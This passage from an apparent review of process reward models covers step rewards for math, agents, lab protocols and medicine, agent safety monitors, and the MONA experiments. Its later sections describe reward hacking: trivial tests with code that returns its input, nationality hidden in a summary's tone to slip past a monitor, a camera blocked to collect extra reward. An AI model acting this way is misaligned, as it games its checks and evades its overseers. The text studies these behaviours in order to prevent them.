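The checked sub-answers raised accuracy by 10.1 and 8.8 points. The step labels raised it by 0.5 and 2.4 points, and mostly made solutions shorter and better organized. The gain from the sub-answers is the largest in any of these recent experiments. It comes partly from rewarding intermediate results that a program can verify, which leaves the policy no learned judge to exploit, and partly from the sub-questions, which show the model during training how to break a problem down.

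Step rewards can therefore still help when answers are checkable, especially on problems where every attempt fails. VeriGate's results with the small model are the strongest evidence against replacing the check with a PRM's scores. It is unclear how far these findings apply to today's leading models, because all the policies in the experiments from 2025 and 2026 had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The experiments also don't show which target is best for training, because they used different models, data and algorithms. Math-Shepherd rewarded success values, Setlur and colleagues rewarded progress, and ScalePRM and VeriGate used PRMs meant to judge correctness. A fair comparison would train the same policy separately on each of the three targets.

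## Agents, medicine and laboratory protocols

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, clicking a button or calling a software tool. Few of these actions are true or false in the way a line of algebra is, so researchers often score them by eventual success or progress. But some actions and judgments still have to meet a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome.

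### Promise and progress in AgentPRM

In *AgentPRM*, Xi and colleagues (2025) argue that agent actions have no clear-cut correctness. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can press the back button and lose only a little time. Another agent may have to leave a page to log in before it can comment there, so a necessary action takes it away from its target.

They conclude that a score should cover both progress and the success value, which they call "promise". The login example only weakly supports this. If the agent can find its way back, logging in raises its chance of posting the comment, so an accurate success value would already credit the action.

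AgentPRM gives each action a single score, *M*, and fits it to estimated success values, Q̂. The loss averages two penalties over all actions:

½(*M*ₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(*M*ₜ − *M*ₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The first term penalizes errors in the value and the second penalizes errors in its change, with β = 1. The second penalty is zero if the score is 0.1 too high for two successive actions, but 0.04 if it is 0.1 too high for one and 0.1 too low for the next. In search and Best-of-N, however, Xi and colleagues rank by *M* alone. AgentPRM is therefore a success-value model trained to estimate changes in value more accurately, whereas Setlur and colleagues add progress to the ranking.

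To get the labels, the agent attempts each task 16 times from the start, without rollouts from intermediate steps. The label for an action combines the attempt's outcome with the model's own scores for that action and later ones. Without discounting, the outcome has a weight of 0.95^*k* when *k* actions remain, which is about 60% when ten remain.

The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent in a simulated web shop, grid world and crafting game. The beam search kept eight partial attempts and tried eight next actions for each. The figures are success rates in percent, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards.

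| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Search with an ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Search with the outcome as every action's label | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Search with AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each environment had only 90 to 100 test tasks, so the lead on BabyAI could easily be chance, but the leads on the other two environments are substantial. Results fell when Xi and colleagues removed the second penalty, which suggests that learning changes in value helps even when the search ranks by value.

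They also compared their labels with rollout labels, which took 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. Search with the model trained on rollout labels was less successful on WebShop, at 70.5% against 76.0%. But the rollout labels were hard labels from 16 rollouts, and soft labels might have narrowed the gap.

In a reinforcement learning test, AgentPRM improved the agent more steadily than the other reward models did. The only reward was AgentPRM's score for the last action, so the test doesn't show whether rewarding each action helps.

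### When actions cannot be replayed

Rollout labeling requires returning to the same point many times, which is easy with text. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) relies on this to resample individual reasoning steps.

An agent's state also includes the world outside the text. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, resetting a test environment such as a browser session can take seconds to minutes. Running 16 rollouts after each action in a single 20-action attempt requires 320 resets. At 30 seconds each, the resets alone take two hours and 40 minutes. Outside a test environment, the rollouts might change real files or post to the web.

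A restart may also fail to restore the original state. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) explains that a rerun is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what follows, including tool outputs and memory. If a shop has sold out of an item in the meantime, the rollouts measure the chance of success from a different state, and adding more rollouts doesn't correct the error. Simulated environments avoid much of this problem, and *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) still scores agent steps with rollouts. AgentPRM's labels don't require restarting partway through an attempt, but collecting them still takes many complete attempts.

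Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid rollouts altogether. They note that an agent can't take back a sent email or a deleted file to try again. Their score compares the probabilities that two versions of a model give to an action, one from after reinforcement learning (π) and a reference version from before it (π_ref):

progress = β log [π(*a* | *s*) / π_ref(*a* | *s*)]

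An action scores β log 2 if training made it twice as likely and −β log 2 if training made it half as likely. Oh and colleagues prove that this score equals the advantage under the best policy for the training objective, which includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The proof assumes that training reached that best policy, an assumption they can't verify for public models.

Using the score to select the best of eight attempts raised average success across four agent benchmarks from 33.1% for a typical attempt to 38.8% with a Gemma model, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with a Qwen model. The best specially trained reward model reached 33.6% and 54.9%. Oh and colleagues chose how to combine the token scores separately for each task, which favors their method, but they report that a single rule for all tasks also beat the alternatives. The score measures progress towards whatever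 the original training rewarded, which may differ from what the current user wants.

A language model can also judge recorded actions. The judge in *RLAnything* (2026) can accept an action in a text-based game if it "reasonably explores, progresses or completes the task". In *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge scores web actions from −3 to +3 after the attempt has ended, and gives 0 if the effect was immediately undone. A wrong click followed by the back button would therefore receive no penalty.

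Some actions can be checked mechanically. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Bhat (2026) gives each operation a contract, a specification that its output must satisfy. A program can check, for example, that a tool call names an existing tool and supplies the right types of data. This restores a form of step correctness, but a well-formed call can still be the wrong action.

### Errors in laboratory protocols

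For a laboratory protocol, a rollout would mean running the experiment. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to check the written procedure before anyone carries it out. The model checks for unsuitable operations, wrong materials, invalid settings and missing prerequisites.

Shao and colleagues give the example of a five-step procedure for assembling a genome. The second step should align sequencing reads with a draft assembly, but in an altered version it aligns the draft with itself. They label the steps 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, marking only the line that needs changing. The first-error rule common in mathematics would give 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because every later step builds on the faulty alignment. A separate prediction covers whether the whole protocol is sound. A later step can still be wrong in its own right, for instance if it needs a material that no earlier step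 has produced.

Their standard also differs from step correctness in mathematics because it takes later steps into account. Whether an operation is suitable can depend on how the rest of the procedure uses its result. When Shao and colleagues removed the summary of the complete protocol from the step predictions, F1 fell by 3.2 points.

Language models created most of the errors by altering existing protocols, and they also proposed the labels. Two reviewers with biological expertise independently checked the protocols the team had collected itself, but not those from an existing dataset. The test set has 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 11.5% are wrong. BioPRM found 70.3% of the wrong steps, and 85.0% of the steps it flagged were wrong, for an F1 of 76.9 (here the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The best general-purpose model reached 57.7, but BioPRM had trained on errors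 made in the same way as those in the test. Its accuracy on scientists' own mistakes is unknown.

BioPRM was weakest on missing prerequisites, where it found and correctly classified only 49% of the errors. A step with this fault may look fine by itself, so the model has to track what earlier steps have produced or used up.

### Rubrics for medical reasoning

A model can answer a medical question correctly but cite evidence that doesn't support the answer. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards how a model uses evidence as well as its final answer. The model answers medical exam questions and can search the literature several times before giving its final answer.

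A language-model judge scores each step against 15 yes-or-no criteria that the team developed with clinicians. The criteria cover the five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. The judge uses only the criteria that fit the step. For example, a search has to target a specific gap in knowledge, and a later step has to represent the retrieved passages accurately.

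Training compares each step's score with those of other steps that followed similar evidence. The credit for a step is

outcome advantage + 0.05 × process advantage

The process advantage measures how well the model performed the step compared with the alternatives. It is a relative form of step correctness and doesn't measure the change in the chance of success.

With step-level rewards, average accuracy across seven benchmarks was 47.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 61.2% for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.0% and 56.5% with outcome rewards alone. Accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8% when every step in an attempt received the same rubric-based reward, so it mattered which step received the credit. Under a shared reward, an early search can lose credit because the model later misread the results. The gains over outcome rewards shrank to 1.1 and 2.1 points when the models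 were first trained on a stronger model's worked solutions.

The criteria reward visible behavior, which a model can imitate. One requires the model to name a tempting diagnosis, find evidence against it and switch to a better one. A model that recognizes the disease at once fails this criterion, and another could pass it by inventing a wrong first guess. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria and still make unsupported claims.

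### Harm that a good ending cannot undo

Eventual success is a suitable target for an action's reward when a good outcome makes up for a bad step. It does for a wrong click in a web shop, but not for a leaked medical record, even if the agent then completes its task perfectly.

Suppose an agent has to move a database within a limited number of actions. It succeeds 90% of the time if it makes a backup first and 95% of the time if it doesn't (invented numbers). Success value and progress both favor skipping the backup, because success value counts all failures the same. But a failed move destroys the data unless there is a backup, in which case the agent only has to try again.

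A developer could give data loss a large negative reward, so that the expected outcome includes the harm. Someone would then have to check every attempt for harm, including those that complete the task. Measuring a rare loss with rollouts also means letting the agent cause it repeatedly, which is acceptable only in a test environment.

Actions also differ in how far they can be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing, actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for, and irreversible ones. Once an agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, even a better model can't fully undo it. *POLAR* (2026) turns a similar classification into a score, which is lower for an action that can only be compensated for and zero for one that irreversibly uses something up or has effects outside the system. A developer could use such a score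 to decide which actions to check before they happen.

In *STEPSAFE*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to make this kind of check before each action. The monitor lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops the agent. The training labels mark three points in a harmful attempt: the first visible sign of risk, the first action that violates a rule, and the last action at which stopping still prevents the harm. For example, if an agent is preparing a report for an outside supplier, opening the customer file may be harmless, but copying private phone numbers into the report could be the first sign of risk. Sending the report would be both the first violation and the last action the monitor could stop to prevent the harm.

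A language model assigned the labels and a second one checked them. The instructions count an attempt at an irreversible operation even if it fails, so an email with private data is a violation even if it bounces. The monitor's reward depends on the stage:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
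| First violation, harm still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Training compares each decision only with other decisions at the same point in the same recorded attempt, so later events don't affect its credit. Training also avoids the replay problem, because "continue" reveals the next recorded action.

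Gu and colleagues tested the monitor on 4,033 recorded attempts from five benchmarks. The version with 4 billion parameters failed to intervene in time in 27.6% of harmful attempts and left 80.0% of safe ones uninterrupted. Their summary measure, Youden's J, is the share of harmful attempts flagged plus the share of safe ones left alone, minus 100%. This version scored 53.0, and one with 8 billion parameters scored 54.4. The best earlier open monitor scored 46.2, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.6. ShieldAgent, a stricter monitor, missed only 4.7% of harmful attempts but interrupted 65.3% of safe ones.

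In a separate comparison of training methods, the monitor missed 26.4% of harmful attempts when its credit depended only on the current decision, 31.5% when every decision in a run shared one reward, and 38.3% with a method that included later rewards. But the first monitor also interrupted the most safe attempts, so it was only slightly better at telling harmful attempts from safe ones, with a J of 41.2 against 39.6 for the shared reward and 38.8 for the method that included later rewards.

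## Whether outcome-derived step scores keep the safety case for process supervision

Process supervision means giving feedback on a model's reasoning instead of only on its final result. Some of its early advocates valued it for safety as well as accuracy. They had human judgments of reasoning in mind, so their argument may not apply to step scores computed from final answers.

### The original argument

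*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), an essay from the research organization Ought, gives two reasons to avoid training on outcomes. For long-term tasks such as policy decisions, outcomes may arrive too late to learn from. Any measure of outcomes is also a proxy, and a capable system may learn to satisfy it by corrupting the measurement. Stuhlmüller and Byun contrast an AI business adviser that learns from decisions that turned out well with one that learns from decisions a careful supervisor approved before the results were known.

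In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action on its own merits, the assistant gains nothing from such steering, because later ratings don't count towards the earlier action. Uesato and colleagues also expect process supervision to favor reasoning that people can follow, since someone has to understand a step to approve it.

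Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. They add that it has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better, because their PRM selected answers more accurately than their ORM. But in the Qwen team's later Best-of-8 tests, PRMs trained on rollout labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, so the gain in accuracy may not depend on human endorsement.

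### How often feedback arrives and where it comes from

The word "process" covers both how often the model gets feedback and what information the feedback contains, and either can vary without the other.

| Source of the feedback | Once per solution | At each step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Answer check | Monte Carlo labels, progress |
| Judgment of the reasoning | ScalePRM's final verdict | Human labels, labels from formal tools |

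Lightman and colleagues argue that feedback at each step makes it easier to learn where a solution went wrong. This advantage comes from the frequency of the feedback, but their safety argument depends on its source. Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates steps could either judge the steps directly or defer to the outcomes that followed.

The text of a step affects its Monte Carlo label only by changing how often the completer reaches the right answer. Suppose that in a flawed set of multiple-choice problems, the longest option is usually right. The line "Option C is the longest, so the answer is C" might raise the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.80 (invented numbers). A human annotator would reject the line as invalid reasoning, but its soft label would be 0.80 on average, its hard label would almost certainly be 1, and its progress would be +0.40.

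The same happens with the assistant that steers its users. If rollouts continue after the steering and are scored on the users' later satisfaction, the steering action gets a high success value. Rating every action this way restores the incentive that Uesato and colleagues wanted to remove.

Rewarding progress doesn't remove the incentive to fool the outcome measure. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that rewarding the total progress of a solution leaves the best policy unchanged. This is an advantage if the outcome measure is sound, but if the best way to score well is to fool the measure, fooling it remains the best policy. Measuring progress under a separate prover may help a little when each step is credited only with its own progress, because a trick that the prover can't complete earns no progress reward.

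Human labels are not fully independent of outcomes either, because the annotators in both studies knew the right answers. Uesato and colleagues also had so few step labels that they initialized their PRM with the ORM's parameters. Human labels still differ from outcome-derived scores because an annotator can reject a step that leads to the right answer.

### Arguments in defense of outcome-derived scores

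Models trained on outcomes may still learn to score steps by their correctness, as Uesato and colleagues' outcome-supervised reward model seemed to do on grade-school math problems. But where an invalid shortcut often leads to the right answer, a model that predicts success accurately has to score the shortcut highly.

Another defense is that mathematics limits the damage, since most faulty mathematical reasoning leads to a wrong answer that a program can catch. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that at least 99% of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are correct. The checkers' main fault is rejecting right answers in unexpected formats. But the 99% figure covers only final answers. Gupta and Joshi note that if the goal is valid reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is also a checker error.

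Other checkers are easier to fool. In one logic benchmark, models are supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tests only the labels they predict. Trained models learned to list the labels instead, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. On 28.5% of sampled software engineering tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests even though it was known to be wrong. Scoring rollouts with such checkers would give credit to the steps that led to these false passes.

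The most serious reply is that correctness labels are also flawed. Lightman and colleagues accepted labelers who matched the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, which leaves room for error. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. They also report that after a policy was trained against a PRM, rephrasing its responses removed 43% of its gain in reward, so much of what it had learned was style. Uesato and colleagues add that the written steps may not match the model's internal reasoning, so flawless steps don't prove that the process was sound.

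A correctness PRM can thus be less reliable in practice than an outcome check, which weakens the case for using it as the only reward. But outcome-derived scores still don't measure whether a step is correct. Better annotators or formal checks can reduce errors in correctness labels, while extra rollouts only give a more precise estimate of how often the shortcut works.

Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a compromise in which their business adviser imitates the choices people make before they know the results, and uses a predictor of long-term results only to choose among options that look about equally good. The equivalent for written solutions would be to have a judge reject invalid steps and to rank the rest by success value. The longest-option line would then be rejected however often it worked, if the judge recognized the fault.

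### An overseer's forecast as the target

A fourth possible target is an overseer's own forecast of how useful a step will be. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use it to prevent reward hacking, which is behavior that earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. They focus on hacks that need at least two steps, neither of which is enough alone. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two training methods choose an action *a* in state *s* to maximize different sums:

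- Ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + the overseer's approval of *a* in *s*

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is "myopic" because it never credits earlier steps with rewards from later ones, so any planning ahead has to come from the overseer.

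The forecast is about the future, like a success value, but the overseer makes it without seeing what follows. It also differs from step correctness, because an overseer could give a low forecast to valid steps such as an empty restatement or the long multiplication of 7^100. PRM800K's "positive" label comes close to this target.

Farquhar and colleagues say that approval must not depend on the observed consequences of an action, and they cite Math-Shepherd's labels as an example of what this rules out. They rank six kinds of approval by how much each depends on outcomes. The safest rewards an action only if it would help the overseer carry out the overseer's own plan. The next safest uses a forecast of how useful the action will be if the agent continues, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. Rollout labels fall near the other end, where an AI policy finishes the task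 in a simulator and the result becomes the approval. They warn that a perfect simulator gives similar incentives to ordinary reinforcement learning. For a written solution the simulation is nearly perfect, because continuing the text is the task itself.

### What the MONA experiments found

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. This model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

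In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The applicant's cash flow predicted the "right" decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with MONA reached roughly this level. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it while almost never triggering the monitor, because it had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's didn't.

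Both methods received the same step-level rewards in these two experiments, so the comparison shows that judging each step is not enough to prevent hacking if earlier steps are also credited with later rewards. Training then reinforces steps that score well and also set up a later hack.

In a further test on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues kept the myopic training but replaced the language model's rating of the summary. A frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. This approval is an outcome-derived score, because it is a success value estimated from a rollout with the frozen model as the completer. The hack returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. A separate completer removes the incentive for a model to coordinate with its own later steps, but the model can still learn to exploit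 the completer.

In the third setting, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then collect two rewards. Using the released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that the final hacking rate was 91.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% with MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9% of the time.

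That approval came from a policy already known to behave as intended, which a real overseer wouldn't have. Heath replaced it with trained classifiers. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to training for only 1,536 steps instead of about a million. An agent that mostly fails at the task has few chances to hack, so we still don't know whether a learned forecast is safe.

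### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues expect models trained with MONA to get less measured reward than those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, almost by definition. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who can't see the point of such a move won't approve it, so a model trained with MONA probably wouldn't learn it. They don't recommend MONA for training today's models, both because of this and because the risks from current systems are limited.

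The experiments provide little evidence about the size of this loss. In the two language-model tasks, the extra reward that MONA missed came from hacking, so losing it was an improvement. On the grid, poorer forecasts made the myopic agent less likely to complete the task, and without any approval the agent could solve it only by planning further ahead.

MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers. A false but convincing reasoning step is the same kind of hack, so a reward that forecasts usefulness is as vulnerable to it as one that labels correctness.

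In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, which predates MONA, Byrnes accepts that this kind of training solves the narrow problem it addresses. But he expects models to learn to manipulate their auditors with increasingly elaborate explanations, and he thinks they may still develop long-term goals that the training never rewarded. He also thinks the method greatly reduces performance. For example, if an AI designing an airplane proposed asking a bolt supplier what temperature it used to temper its steel, an auditor would have to recognize this as the one useful question among thousands of similar ones, which could require repeating much of the design work.

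This problem is smaller in mathematics, where the overseer can read the whole prefix. Scoring steps for correctness also avoids part of the problem, because a checker can confirm that a surprising step is valid without knowing what it is for. A proof step as surprising as Move 37 would get a low forecast of success but full marks for correctness. A business decision has no comparable test of validity, so its overseer has to rely on a forecast or wait for the outcome.
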